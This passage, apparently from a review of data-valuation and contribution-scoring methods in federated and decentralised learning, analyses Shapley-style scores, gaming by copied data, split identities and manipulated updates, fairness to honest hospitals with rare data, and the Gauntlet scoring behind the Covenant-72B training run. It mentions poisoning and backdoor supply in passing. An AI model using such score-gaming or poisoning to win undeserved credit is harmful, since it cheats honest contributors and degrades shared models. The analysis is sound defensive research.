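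How an organiser groups honest contributors can matter just as much. Lee and colleagues grouped the records of 442 diabetes patients by different combinations of sex, age and body mass index, then added up the scores for each age group. When each group of records counted as one player, each of the three age groups came first under at least one grouping. With the new score, the youngest group always came first.

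However, the Faithful Group Shapley Value doesn't prevent exaggeration. It is a sum of Shapley values for blocks, the same kind of score that clients raised by 106 to 210 percent in tests by Zheng and colleagues. Zheng and colleagues' theorem requires zero weight for measurements on part of a client's data, but the sum gives them some weight. No score can therefore satisfy both that requirement and all of the axioms proposed by Lee and colleagues.

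The safer score depends on who does the retraining. An organiser who holds all the data can use the Faithful Group Shapley Value without relying on contributors' reports. If clients do the retraining, Truth-Shapley seems the better choice, provided the server can verify who they are. Verifying identities is easy with three hospitals but much harder with anonymous participants.

### Copied data

Besides regrouping, a provider can gain from a second account by putting a complete copy of its dataset there. In the example with two identical datasets, the Faithful Group Shapley Value then also gives the provider 2/3, because the three copies are interchangeable and the provider owns two of them. Lee and colleagues suggest removing duplicates before scoring but describe copying as an open problem for utilities in general.

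Han and colleagues showed in 2022 that when returns diminish as data are added, the Banzhaf value and leave-one-out can discourage a provider from copying its own data. In an example with two providers, each has a Banzhaf value of 1/2. If one registers a copy of its data under a second account, each of the three accounts gets 1/4, so the copier's total stays at 1/2. Adding a third account lowers that total to 3/8. But the first copy also cuts the honest provider's score from 1/2 to 1/4. If the organiser divides a fixed sum in proportion to the scores, that one copy gives the copier 2/3 of it.

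These scores don't stop people who have no data of their own from earning credit by copying someone else's. Suppose one provider's dataset gives full utility and somebody else submits a copy. The Banzhaf and Shapley values both give the copier half the credit. Leave-one-out gives both contributors zero, so the original provider loses all credit because someone copied the data.

Another approach changes the utility itself. Falconer and colleagues use an idea from causal inference, though Lee and colleagues note that the utility it needs isn't always available. Volume-based Shapley measures data in a way that copies don't affect, but its scores were no better than random ones in OpenDataVal.

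### Grouping copies before scoring

Burnat and Davidson score clusters of similar data instead of accounts. The organiser links any two submitted items that appear to be versions of the same thing, using evidence such as identical files, similar content or licence records. Items connected by a chain of links form a cluster. The organiser then puts each cluster into a standard form, for example by keeping one copy of identical items, and computes Shapley or Banzhaf values with the clusters as players. They call the results quotient semivalues. The pay of account i is

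$$p_i=\sum_k a_{i,k}\,\phi_k,$$

where φ_k is the score of cluster k and a_{i,k} is the account's share of it.

A provider gains nothing from extra copies or accounts if its cluster contains only its own data. A cluster's value is harder to divide when the cluster has several owners. In the example with two identical datasets, all three accounts fall into one cluster worth 1, and equal sharing again gives the provider with two accounts 2/3. Burnat and Davidson point out that the organiser would receive the same submissions if three independent providers happened to hold the same data. The organiser can't tell these cases apart by comparing the data, so it needs evidence of who owns the accounts.

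Under this method, a provider gains nothing from a manipulation that leaves the clusters unchanged and doesn't increase the provider's total share of any cluster. Otherwise, the theorem bounds the gain by the sum of four errors: extra shares within clusters, altered copies that form new clusters, changes in the scores of existing clusters, and ordinary estimation error. The bound applies only if each of the provider's original clusters still has a counterpart after the manipulation.

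The main test used artificial data from eight providers with 60 examples each. The table gives the attacker's total pay divided by what it would have earned honestly, so 1 means no gain.

| What the provider did | Shapley, by account | Banzhaf, by account | Shapley, similar items grouped | Shapley, true owners known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split its data among three accounts | 1.60 | 0.93 | 1.61 | 1.00 |
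| Added exact copies and extra accounts | 1.74 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Added altered copies and extra accounts | 1.74 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Flipped some of its labels | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Grouping similar items removes the gain from copying but does not stop contributors gaining from a plain split, because the parts have no items in common. The results in the last column required a perfect list of owners, which a real organiser would have to get from identity checks or contracts. The Banzhaf value discouraged all four actions without grouping, but this result is for raw scores. Dividing a fixed sum in proportion to those scores could make splitting profitable again.

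The last row shows a provider with wrong labels rather than false names. It earned less, but still received 57 percent of its honest pay under the Shapley value, with or without grouping. Burnat and Davidson say that poisoning is outside the scope of their method.

### When honest providers look alike

Grouping can cost honest providers money when the organiser mistakes their data for copies. Two collections of horse photographs may look alike even though neither was copied. Even if each link between providers seems minor, chains of links can join all providers into one cluster.

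Burnat and Davidson tested the effect of wrongly linking accounts by adding false links at random. When they linked 40 percent of unrelated pairs and split each cluster's pay equally among its accounts, the attacker earned 2.46 times its honest pay, compared with 1.71 times without grouping. Missing 40 percent of the true links raised the gain to only 1.13 times. With 20 percent false links, splitting each cluster's pay by the number of distinct items each account owned, instead of equally, cut the gain from 1.80 to 1.38 times.

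Tests on real data had similar problems when the similarity threshold was too low. Four providers held pictures from STL-10, an image collection. Altered copies earned nothing extra with no defence, but grouping doubled the attacker's pay at thresholds of 0.65 or below. Equal sharing would have this effect if everything fell into one cluster, because the attacker would hold three of the six accounts and get half of the money instead of a quarter. Each honest provider's share would fall from a quarter to a sixth.

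Without a defence, the attack gained at most 7 percent in the two image tests, so they provide little evidence of how well grouping stops it. Each provider held its own class, so its copies probably competed mainly with one another. The text results are more useful. On news articles, altered copies raised the attacker's pay to 1.72 times the honest level, and grouping could bring it back to 1.00.

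The threshold has to suit the data. For the news articles, Burnat and Davidson calculated a usable range of 0.84 to 0.92. A lower threshold merges too many honest providers, and a higher one misses altered copies. Burnat and Davidson made these copies by adding random noise to each article's numerical representation. A paraphrase or synthetic article, which the reported tests don't include, may differ more from its source. If its similarity fell below 0.84, any threshold low enough to catch it would also merge too many honest providers.

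Grouping also saves little computation when most items are unique, because the number of clusters is close to the number of items. One run with eight providers, each with 100 news articles, took two hours and 19 minutes. Burnat and Davidson suggest dealing with both copying and regrouping by forming clusters first and then adding up the clusters' Shapley values for each provider, as in the Faithful Group Shapley Value. This still requires a rule for dividing clusters that have several owners.

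### Credit without damage

Neither Truth-Shapley nor the rules against identity splitting check the updates that clients send in ordinary federated training. *ACE* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2024) showed that clients with poor data can obtain high scores by manipulating their updates. Its attack misled five scoring methods, including the federated Shapley value, and six countermeasures proved inadequate, among them adapted versions of Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) found that a single client can substantially raise its score under several methods without triggering defences that look for unusual updates.

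In both cases the attackers received undeserved credit, while the final model stayed accurate. Xu and colleagues made preserving accuracy one of their goals because a client with poor data also benefits from a good model. The attacks harm the other contributors. In one example from Gao and colleagues, most honest clients' shares fell, although a few stayed the same or rose slightly.

These results weaken the case for trusting high scorers, though they don't show that a client can ruin a model and still rank near the top. That would be harder, because an update that lowers accuracy usually also lowers a score based on accuracy. FedIF's running average protects a client with a good record for several rounds after it starts sending harmful updates, and a manipulated record would give the same protection. A client planting a backdoor may not need to manipulate its score, because its useful data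 can already give it a high score.

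## Honest contributors with rare data

A supplier with a backdoor can earn a high score, and an honest contributor with useful data can get a low one. Suppose a hospital treats many patients from a group that is rare elsewhere. Adding its data raises the model's accuracy on that group from 40 to 80 percent and lowers accuracy on everyone else by three percentage points, perhaps because the same symptoms point to different diseases in the two groups. If a share t of the validation set comes from the rare group, the hospital changes the utility by

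$$40t-3(1-t)$$

percentage points. At t = 5 percent, utility falls by 0.85 points and the hospital looks harmful. At 50 percent, it rises by 18.5 points. The sign changes at 3/43, or about 7 percent.

The hospital's data does a little harm on common inputs and helps greatly on rare ones. A backdoored supplier's data has the opposite effects, so the same formula applies with the signs reversed. Scoring both on a validation set with few rare cases therefore gives the attacker a good score and the hospital a bad one.

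The fall of 0.85 points may be a real effect rather than a measurement error. If 5 percent of future patients belong to the rare group, then for every 1,000 patients the hospital's data lead to 20 more correct diagnoses in that group and 28.5 fewer among the rest. An organiser who cares only about the total should leave the hospital out, while one who cares most about the worst-served patients should keep it. The score can't settle this, because the organiser already decided how much each group counts by choosing the validation set.

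Near the turning point, chance determines whether the hospital's score is positive or negative. If 7 percent of patients belong to the rare group, a random validation set of 200 contains 14 of them on average, but it could easily contain 10 or 18. The hospital scores −0.85 with 10 and +0.87 with 18.

### Rare data and wrong labels look alike

Contributors with unusual data have fared badly in several tests. The Nottingham health centre received a negative score, and Multi-Krum never selected the few honest clients that held the digits 0, 1 and 2. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) cites work by Touat and colleagues, who found that standard robust methods may filter out honest clients with rare data, particularly from minority groups. Distance scores such as that of Li and colleagues probably share this weakness, because the data from a hospital with unusual patients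 are far from the validation set even if every record is correct.

Wu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *FedPCA*, trace the problem to the loss. A model has a high loss on rare data because it has trained on few such examples. It has a high loss on wrong labels because they contradict what it has learned from other clients. Methods designed for fairness give clients with a high loss more weight, so that the model improves where it is worst, while methods designed for robustness give them less. Suppose a client with common data has a loss of 0.4, one with rare data 1.2 and one with wrong labels 1.3:

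| Weighting rule | Common data | Rare data | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the loss | 14% | 41% | 45% |
| In inverse proportion to the loss | 61% | 20% | 19% |

Neither rule can help the client with rare data without also helping the one with wrong labels.

Wu and colleagues tested four fairness methods on photographs of skin disease, divided among 20 clients. Four clients had images with added noise, which stood in for rare data, and two had labels flipped at random throughout their data. They then combined each fairness method with a robust one. The table gives the final model's accuracy in percent on clean or noisy test images, whichever was lower. FedCE is the contribution score from *Fair Federated Medical Image Segmentation via Client Contribution Estimation*, adapted to classification.

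| Fairness method | Alone | Combined with a robust method |
|---|---|---|
| q-FedAvg | 43.4 | 38.7 |
| FedCE | 42.0 | 39.0 |
| FedGA | 48.0 | 22.7 |
| FedISM | 37.4 | 29.2 |

The robust methods hurt the worse-served group in all four combinations. But on CIFAR-10, with a fifth of the clients mislabelled, two of the same four combinations raised that group's figure. The combinations were also rather crude, since the team merged the models that the two methods had produced.

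### A filter that helps rare contributors

FedPCA, the method that Wu and colleagues propose, adds a second measurement that ignores the client's labels. The dispersion score measures how far apart the model places different clusters of a client's examples:

$$S_k=\log\frac{\sum_j n_{k,j}\,\lVert\bar\mu_k-\mu_{k,j}\rVert^2}{C-1}$$

Here n_{k,j} is the number of client k's examples in cluster j, μ_{k,j} is the average of the model's internal representations of them, μ̄_k is the average over all the client's examples, and C is the number of classes. Rare images tend to have a high loss and a low dispersion, because the model can't separate them well. Ordinary images with wrong labels have a high loss despite a high dispersion, because the model separates them well but its predictions don't match the labels. The server sorts the clients into three groups by loss and dispersion. One version of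 the method drops all data from the group whose loss is too high for its dispersion.

Wu and colleagues added this filter to the same four fairness methods and tested them on CIFAR-10 and brain scans. The table again shows the lower of the two accuracies.

| Fairness method | CIFAR-10, no filter | CIFAR-10, filter | Brain scans, no filter | Brain scans, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q-FedAvg | 65.7 | 74.1 | 75.4 | 77.0 |
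| FedCE | 59.8 | 75.8 | 75.9 | 77.6 |
| FedGA | 58.5 | 71.2 | 75.4 | 78.6 |
| FedISM | 69.1 | 81.7 | 72.9 | 80.1 |

The filter helped in all eight cases. This is the best evidence that contributors with rare data should want somebody to score and filter other contributors' data, because wrong labels harm a model they will all use. Bad data also cost honest contributors money. In the example with A, B and C, removing C would raise A's and B's Shapley values from 0.357 to 0.40 each.

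However, noisy images are an easy kind of rare data for this filter, because noise lowers the dispersion. If a hospital's patients have familiar symptoms that more often mean a different disease, the model would separate the patients well but still get many diagnoses wrong. The hospital would then have high loss and high dispersion, just like a client with wrong labels. The server also always looks for three groups, so it might well flag a client even if every label were right. The main tests did not cover this case, because they all included mislabelled clients. Clients also calculate their own loss and dispersion, so a dishonest client could report false values.

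Another way to avoid the conflict is to train a personalised model for each client, as Ditto (2021) does. A hospital could then have a model that suits its own patients even if the server gave its update little weight in the shared model. But the hospital would need data from enough patients to train its model, and people from the rare group who go to a different hospital would not benefit.

Later work has returned to the shared model. *FedTilt* (2025) uses separate settings to emphasise neglected data and to suppress outliers. In a toy example, two clients ended up with similar accuracy despite the outliers, but this is a much simpler case than a federation of hospitals. Sudlow, Naline and Bouchenak (2026), in *Automated Data Error Cleaning Impact on Federated Learning Utility and Fairness*, still describe the effect of data cleaning on fairness in federated learning as "largely unexplored".

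*FairRFL* (Augello, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) studies "selfish" clients, which alter their training to pull the shared model towards their own data, making it worse for other clients. The hospital's honest update has much the same effect, so a server that looks for selfish clients might well flag the hospital.

### How many honest clients a cautious server drops

Wu and colleagues' main results are accuracies, which don't measure how often the server rejects an honest client. For defences that drop a fixed number of clients per round, the false-positive rate can be roughly estimated from the rule itself. Valadi, Qiu and colleagues (2023) point out in *FedVal* that such a server has to drop more clients than it expects to be malicious, because random selection sometimes picks more attackers than usual.

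Suppose a fifth of a large federation is malicious and the server selects ten clients per round, so that a round has two attackers on average. If the server drops the two worst clients, at least one attacker gets through in 32 percent of rounds, even if the ranking is perfect. Dropping four cuts this to 3 percent, but the server also drops about two honest clients per round, a quarter of the honest ones it selected. The honest clients with the most unusual data will be dropped repeatedly.

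Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi (2025), in *Fairness in Federated Learning*, write that a false alarm can cause an honest client to lose its reputation, its place in future projects, its payments and its chances of working with others. Tsai, Yen and Chen (2026), in *Assessing the Impacts of Imperfect Datasets on Client Selections in Federated Learning*, note that leaving out clients with uneven or noisy data may help, but that heavily biased selection may also degrade learning.

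### Rankings by something other than accuracy

The hospital's score changed sign when the mix of patients changed. Rankings can also change when the utility measures a different quality of the model. Pejo (2026), in *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, scored the same clients by four utilities:

- accuracy
- fairness, which is higher the more equally often the model gives a certain prediction to two groups
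- reliability, the share of predictions that stay the same when random noise is added to the input
- resilience, the share of correct predictions that survive tiny changes designed to fool the model

He estimated Shapley values for four or 20 clients on income records, CIFAR-10 photographs and film reviews. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the accuracy score when the clients' data were uneven. The film reviews had no groups to compare.

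| Data | Clients | Fairness | Reliability | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income records | 4 | −0.16 | −0.15 | −0.13 |
| Income records | 20 | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | −0.10 | −0.32 | −0.39 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.01 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Film reviews | 4 | – | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Film reviews | 20 | – | −0.02 | −0.01 |

With 20 clients, a client's rank by accuracy barely predicts its rank by the other measures. Pejo concludes that the measures are largely independent, with a few exceptions. The 20-client results fit that conclusion, but with four clients, 11 of the 16 correlations, including those for even data, were above 0.1 in absolute value.

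Some of the disagreement is probably noise. Most scores varied a lot, and two noisy rankings correlate weakly even if the true values agree. The larger correlations with four clients are also weak evidence, since two unrelated rankings of four clients have a typical correlation of 0.58 in either direction. The negative values on CIFAR-10 may also arise because reliability and resilience fell from about 0.9 to between 0.05 and 0.3 during training while accuracy rose. A client that speeds up training therefore probably scores higher on accuracy and lower on the other two.

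Pejo's fairness score wouldn't necessarily help the hospital, because it ignores whether the predictions are right. A model that diagnoses a disease in 10 percent of each group gets a perfect score, even if it picks the wrong patients in the rare group. To reward the hospital, the organiser has to measure accuracy in the rare group directly. The server can keep a separate score for each group, much as NASH keeps one for each validation example. The organiser would learn far more from a large positive score for rare patients and a small negative one for the others than from a single score of −0.85.

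### What a negative score should mean for pay

A negative score tells the server that the model may do better if it excludes a contributor, but it is less clear how the score should affect pay. Suppose four hospitals share $1,000 and their Shapley values are $400, $400, $300 and −$100. Taken literally, the fourth hospital owes the others $100. If the organiser pays it nothing instead, the other three are due $1,100 but only $1,000 is available, so their pay has to fall by 9 percent.

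There is a reasonable case for charging contributors whose data scores below zero. Suppose 100 contributors supply worthless data and the organiser measures each one's effect on accuracy with an error of 0.001. About half will score above zero by luck. If the organiser pays for positive scores and ignores negative ones, the group is paid for a total score of about 0.04, which is 5 percent of the money if the finished model's accuracy is 0.80. Charging those who score below zero would cancel out these payments on average.

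The case against charging seems stronger. An honest hospital can't predict how its records will combine with everyone else's, or which patients the organiser will put in the validation set. Its score may also be low because somebody else cheated, as in the tests of Gao and colleagues. An organiser who knows that some data are harmful can stop using them, so it is odd to bill the supplier instead. A saboteur would avoid the bill by abandoning the account. Hospitals that might be billed for accurate records would probably stay away, and those with the most unusual patients would have the most reason to.

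A better rule might be to add up each contributor's scores over the whole project, including the negative ones, and pay nothing if the total is below zero. Random errors would then largely cancel, and no contributor would owe money. Fines make sense only when the evidence could not have come from an honest contributor, which is the standard PoCQ uses for permanent removal.

### Redundant data and excluded contributors

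Correct data can also earn little because somebody else has the same kind. As with copied datasets, the Shapley value splits the credit, so if two hospitals have equivalent data, each earns half of what it would have earned alone. A low price is reasonable for a buyer deciding whether to acquire another similar dataset. It's less reasonable as payment for work, because the second hospital spent as much on collecting its records as the first.

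Redundant data also has benefits that accuracy doesn't measure. The project can continue if one hospital withdraws, and two independent hospitals reporting the same unusual pattern are good evidence that the pattern is real. For a hospital with rare patients, similar data from a second hospital could be the best protection against being mistaken for an attacker. But paying full price for repeated data would reward people who copy it, so any bonus for redundancy should depend on proof that the contributor collected its own data.

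Taik and colleagues point out that clients already bear costs for computing, communication and sometimes organisation. One compromise would be to pay each client a fixed fee that covers these costs, then divide the remaining money according to score. Honest contributors with redundant or unusual data would then at least not lose money by taking part.

Excluded contributors can also have a claim to credit or compensation. If the server drops a client after 60 of 100 rounds, the final model still builds on the client's earlier updates, and the client should receive whatever credit those updates earned. If the exclusion was a mistake, the client has also lost later income and perhaps access to the model. Unless there is evidence of misconduct, the organiser should at least cover the client's costs and let it use the finished model.

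The people who decide which contributors to exclude may profit from excluding them. If contributors divide a fixed sum, each exclusion raises the pay of those who remain. If the organiser keeps unpaid shares, the organiser gains instead. The final decision should rest with someone who doesn't profit from it.

### Weaker models for weak contributors

Some schemes reward clients with a better model instead of money. The principle, called collaborative fairness, is that clients' rewards should be proportional to their contributions. In 2021, Xinyi Xu and colleagues proposed a scheme that gives weaker models to weak contributors. This approach appeals to competing companies because a company that sends useless updates gets little in return. Such schemes do less to protect the model, since bad updates still enter the average unless the server also filters them.

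If the hospital scores −0.85, it receives a weaker model, and its patients get worse diagnoses although their records were correct. Taik and colleagues object more generally that in medicine or finance, a weaker model harms the patient or customer rather than the institution that supplied the data. If the server hands out weaker models during training, the hospital also starts each round at a disadvantage, which could lower its next score.

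Taik and colleagues reviewed 121 papers on fairness and bias in federated learning. Of the 26 on collaborative fairness, only one ran experiments on data relevant to its stated use. They complain that these papers often treat penalties for low contributors as fair by definition, whereas work on robustness often acknowledges false alarms and provides ways to correct them. They allow that the approach may seem reasonable between companies of equal power. The review doesn't estimate how many of the penalised clients are honest. But a single score can't rule out that a low scorer is honest, like the hospital, so withholding the better model is hard to defend where patients depend on it.

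### Balanced validation sets

The most direct remedy is to put more rare cases in the validation set or to score them separately. Valadi and colleagues do both. Their server has a validation set with equal numbers of each label. For every label k, client d receives

$$\max\Bigl(1,\Bigl(\frac{L_k}{\bar L}\Bigr)^{s_2}\Bigr)\cdot\frac{s_1\,(L_k-L_{k,d})}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}+3s_1,$$

and its total determines its weight. L_k is the clients' average loss on label k, L̄ is their average loss on all labels, L_{k,d} is client d's own loss on label k, and MAD_k measures how widely the losses on that label vary. The constants s₁ and s₂ set the strength of the two effects. If the loss on a label is 1.5 times the overall average and s₂ is 3, a client's advantage on that label counts about 3.4 times as much. The last term gives an average client a positive weight, so it keeps some influence.

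They report that accuracy on under-represented labels rose from 32 to 53 percent, and that the defence still worked when 80 percent of clients were malicious. They also say ten validation examples per class could be enough for substantial protection.

Balancing the groups can reward data that lowers overall accuracy. Suppose another hospital's data raises accuracy on the rare group by four points and lowers it on everyone else by three. With equal weight for both groups, the hospital scores +0.5, although its data lowers accuracy by 2.65 points in a population where 5 percent of patients are in the rare group. Small groups also make the scores noisy. If the validation set contains only 20 patients from the rare group and they count for half of the utility, one changed diagnosis among them moves the utility by 2.5 points.

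The organiser also has to know that the rare group exists. If only one hospital treats such patients, only that hospital can supply validation examples, so it would be helping to evaluate its own data. Independent doctors could check those examples first. Extra credit for rare data also gives dishonest clients a reason to fake it. In tests by Gao and colleagues, the attacker generated synthetic examples of labels that were scarce or missing in its own data.

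### Reduced weight and appeal

Wu and colleagues also tested a milder alternative to dropping all data from suspicious clients. A suspicious client keeps only the images on which the shared model is at least 90 percent confident, and trains on the model's predictions instead of the client's own labels. In seven comparisons on three datasets, accuracy for the worse-served group differed by at most 0.7 points between the two versions, so leniency towards clients with wrong labels had little effect on it.

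Keeping only the records the model is confident about might not help an honest hospital much. The model is least likely to be confident about rare patients, so the hospital would probably keep its most ordinary records and lose the ones that made it useful. Reducing the hospital's weight without removing any records would preserve more information about the rare group, but if the hospital is the only source of that information, even a moderate reduction could leave those patients badly served.

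An appeal could add evidence that the scores don't contain. The hospital first needs to know why the server rejected it. *RAB2-DEF* (2024) describes a defence that aims to be fair to clients with poor data and can give visual explanations. However, attackers can also study explanations to learn what to avoid.

An independent doctor could then recheck a small random sample of the hospital's records on site, so that no patient data leave the building. A sample of 30 would contain one or two errors on average if 5 percent of the labels are wrong, and about 15 if half are wrong. Thirty records are therefore enough to distinguish a hospital with unusual patients from one with careless labelling, which the loss alone could not do.

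The same check is much weaker against deliberate poisoning. If an attacker hides 250 poisoned records among 6,000, a sample of 30 contains one or two of them on average, about as many as the ordinary mistakes in an honest hospital's sample. If the attacker instead trains on good data and then alters its update, all 30 records will be correct.

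## Paying strangers to train Covenant-72B

An organiser who accepts contributors from anywhere may not know who they are. Bittensor, a blockchain network, pays people in tokens for work on AI projects. It consists of subnets, each with its own task and reward rules. On Subnet 3, a team from Templar AI, and later Covenant AI, let anybody with suitable hardware register, send in model updates and earn tokens without giving a name or getting approval.

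*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes Gauntlet, the scoring system that determines each participant's pay and whether its updates enter the model. The team first used Gauntlet to train a language model with 1.2 billion parameters, and then to train Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion. In both runs, real participants earned real money, whereas most of the tests described so far used simulated contributors.

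### One round of training

Training works like federated learning, but participants need no private data because the team supplies public text. At the end of each round, participants have a short window to upload their updates to their own cloud storage, where everyone else can read them. A validator scores the updates and posts the results on the blockchain. Bittensor allows several validators per subnet and combines their scores. Each validator stakes tokens, which it can lose for dishonest behaviour. In the 1.2B run, however, the validator with the most tokens staked decided alone whose updates to use.

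In every round, the validator runs checks that need little compute on many participants. It checks that the update arrived within the window and has the right format, and that the participant's copy of the model is up to date. For the last check, each participant sends two values from every block of parameters, and the validator compares them with its own. In the 1.2B run, every parameter moved up or down by the same distance in each round, so the average difference divided by that distance is roughly the number of rounds a participant has fallen behind. The limit is three. For each failed round, the validator multiplies part of the participant's score by 0.75, so five failures in a row reduce that part to less than a quarter of its earlier value.

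The more expensive test covers only a small random sample of participants, five per round in the 1.2B run. The validator measures the model's loss L on some text, applies one participant's update on its own, and measures the loss again:

$$\text{LossScore}=L(\theta,D)-L(\theta-\beta\Delta,D)$$

Here θ is the current model, Δ is the update and D is a random sample of the training data. The step size β is smaller than the one used in training because a single participant's update is noisier than the average of many. For a small step, the score is nearly the same as FedIF's gradient alignment, but the validator measures the change in loss directly. In Shapley terms, the score is the marginal contribution of a participant who joins first, so a copied update earns full credit.

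### Ranks instead of raw scores

A participant who does the same thing in two neighbouring rounds can get very different LossScores. The ranking within a round is more reliable, and Lidin and colleagues found that participants who processed more data tended to rank higher. Gauntlet therefore treats each round as a match between the sampled participants. It uses OpenSkill, a rating system designed for multiplayer games, to raise the ratings of those who do well and lower the others. Beating a highly rated opponent raises a participant's rating more than beating a low-rated one. If A beats B in one round and B beats C in another, A will probably end up rated above C even if the validator never scores A and C in the same round.

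Ranking also discards useful information. Lidin's team write that poor updates get highly negative LossScores, which lets the system reduce a malicious participant's influence quickly. But the rating, as published, uses only the order of the scores, so an update that would wreck the model is ranked last, just as an honest update would be if it helped slightly less than the other four.

The sampling also causes delays. If 25 participants are active and the validator scores five per round, each is scored once every five rounds on average, and about one in nine goes unscored over any given ten rounds. Participants keep their old ratings until they are scored again, so a good record temporarily protects one who turns hostile, as in FedIF.

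### Discouraging copied updates

Because everyone can read the updates, a participant could copy somebody else's and post it before the window closes. It could also register twice and upload the same update from both accounts. Gauntlet counters this by assigning each participant its own portion of the training data in every round. The validator computes the LossScore once on that data and once on random data. A model usually improves more on text it has just trained on, so an honest participant should do better on its assigned data. A copied update was trained on somebody else's portion, so the copier's two scores differ only by chance.

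The validator records the result as +1 or −1 and keeps a running average:

$$\mu^{\text{new}}=\gamma\,\mu^{\text{old}}+(1-\gamma)\,\operatorname{sign}\bigl(\text{LossScore}_{\text{assigned}}-\text{LossScore}_{\text{random}}\bigr)$$

The final score is μ times the OpenSkill rating. If an honest participant does better on its assigned data in 70 percent of the tests, its μ will settle around 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A copier's μ will hover around zero, so even a high rating earns the copier little. With γ = 0.9, a copier's μ would typically stray about 0.23 from zero, so a single reading is weak evidence.

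This check seems to have a gap, because it requires only that a participant's training data include the assigned data. Somebody with two accounts could train one update on the data assigned to both and upload it from each account. Both copies should pass, and they should rank well because the update comes from twice the usual amount of data. Lidin and colleagues don't discuss this case.

### The payment rule

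Gauntlet converts the final scores s into shares of the reward by subtracting the lowest score, raising the result to a power and dividing by the total. The exponent is 2:

$$x_p=\frac{(s_p-s_{\min})^2}{\sum_k(s_k-s_{\min})^2}$$

If the scores are 10, 6 and 2, subtracting the lowest leaves 8, 4 and 0. Their squares are 64, 16 and 0, which add up to 80.

| Rule | Score 10 | Score 6 | Score 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
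| In proportion to the score | 56% | 33% | 11% |
| Lowest score subtracted, exponent 1 | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Lowest score subtracted, exponent 2 | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The designers wanted a few strong participants instead of many weak ones. For example, they wanted somebody with ten processors to combine them to produce one good update, not register ten accounts. Squaring the scores discourages this identity splitting, but only if doubling an account's computing power raises its score, measured above the lowest score, by more than about 41 percent. Otherwise, two accounts with half the power each earn at least as much as one strong account. If the strong account would score 10 and each half would score 8, splitting earns more, because 2 × 8² is 128 and 10² is only 100.

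Unlike Shapley payment, Gauntlet divides the same fixed reward whether or not the round improved the model, and it exaggerates the differences between participants. It also breaks the null player axiom, since a participant who adds nothing still gets paid if somebody else scores lower. In the example, suppose the third participant registers a second account and deliberately earns a score of −10 with it. The scores above the minimum become 20, 16 and 12, and the shares become 50, 32 and 18 percent, so the third participant now gets 18 percent instead of nothing. The gain would be smaller on a live network where idle accounts already keep the minimum near zero.

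A participant's pay also doesn't always match its influence on the model. In the 1.2B run, the 15 participants with the highest scores had equal weight in the combined update, and everyone else had none. The 16th could still earn tokens, although its update was not used and its Shapley value for that round would be zero. Paying for unused work keeps replacements ready for when one of the top 15 drops out.

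### The 1.2B run

The run lasted 20,000 rounds. Participants received a standard training program that processed about 400,000 tokens per round, but they could change it, and each round was long enough for them to process more. If all 15 contributors had kept to the standard amount, the model would have trained on 120 billion tokens. The team could only estimate the real total, which it put at 100 to 200 billion.

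For comparison, they trained a model of the same size conventionally, on 120 billion tokens with 15 simulated participants. The table gives accuracy in percent. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation of a passage.

| Test | Open network | Conventional training |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 51.0 | 51.0 |
| PIQA | 71.4 | 71.9 |
| ARC Easy | 59.2 | 58.9 |

The results are almost identical. The loss fell faster on the open network in the first half of the run, which suggests that participants responded to the rewards by processing more data or tuning their programs. Since nobody knows how much data they used, the comparison doesn't show that the network trained as efficiently as a data centre.

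Lidin and colleagues also ran a simulation with three participants. One processed the standard 400,000 tokens per round, one processed 800,000, and one paused for three rounds and then continued from an outdated model. The ratings soon diverged, and the participant that processed more data ranked highest. None of the three was malicious, so the simulation shows that Gauntlet can detect extra work and technical problems, but not whether it can detect sabotage.

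### Covenant-72B

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, March 2026) reported a run with a model 60 times larger. The participants were well equipped, as each was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 processors. In every round they trained for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates compressed by a factor of more than 146. At that pace, the roughly 6,190 rounds would take about three months without interruptions.

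On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, and 16.9 of them contributed to the model, which accepted at most 20 contributors per round. Gauntlet left out seven or eight participants per round. Some failed the checks or sent poor updates, and others may have been left out because of the cap. The paper doesn't break the number down, so readers can't tell how many attackers the system stopped or how many honest participants it turned away.

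At least 70 different accounts contributed over the whole run. The team call this a lower limit on the number of participants because an account can change hands. But one person could have held several accounts, so the true number could be lower.

The model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. The table compares it with two models of similar size that companies or research groups trained in data centres. The figures show percentage accuracy on multiple-choice tests of science, common sense and general knowledge.

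| | Covenant-72B | K2 (65B) | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| ARC Challenge | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| ARC Easy | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| PIQA | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| HellaSwag | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| MMLU | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |

Covenant-72B beats K2 on three of the seven tests and LLaMA-2-70B on two. That is a good result given that it used about 13 percent less training compute than K2 and 43 percent less than LLaMA-2-70B, estimated by multiplying parameters by tokens. Its lead on MMLU comes from a short final phase, in which participants trained it on 14 billion tokens of higher-quality text. Before that phase it scored 62.5, below both other models. Differences in data and training recipes may therefore explain the gaps in either direction better than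 open participation does.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, calls the Covenant-72B run a meaningful win for distributed training in *ImportAI 449*, but puts the model level with LLaMA-2, which dates from 2023. He estimates that the run used about 160 processors, while leading companies use tens or hundreds of thousands. In January 2026, BTC-ECHO's *Anthropic-Gründer horcht auf* had reported an estimate from the research organisation Epoch AI that decentralised runs were still about 1,000 times smaller than frontier runs. These assessments don't cover the reliability of the scores.

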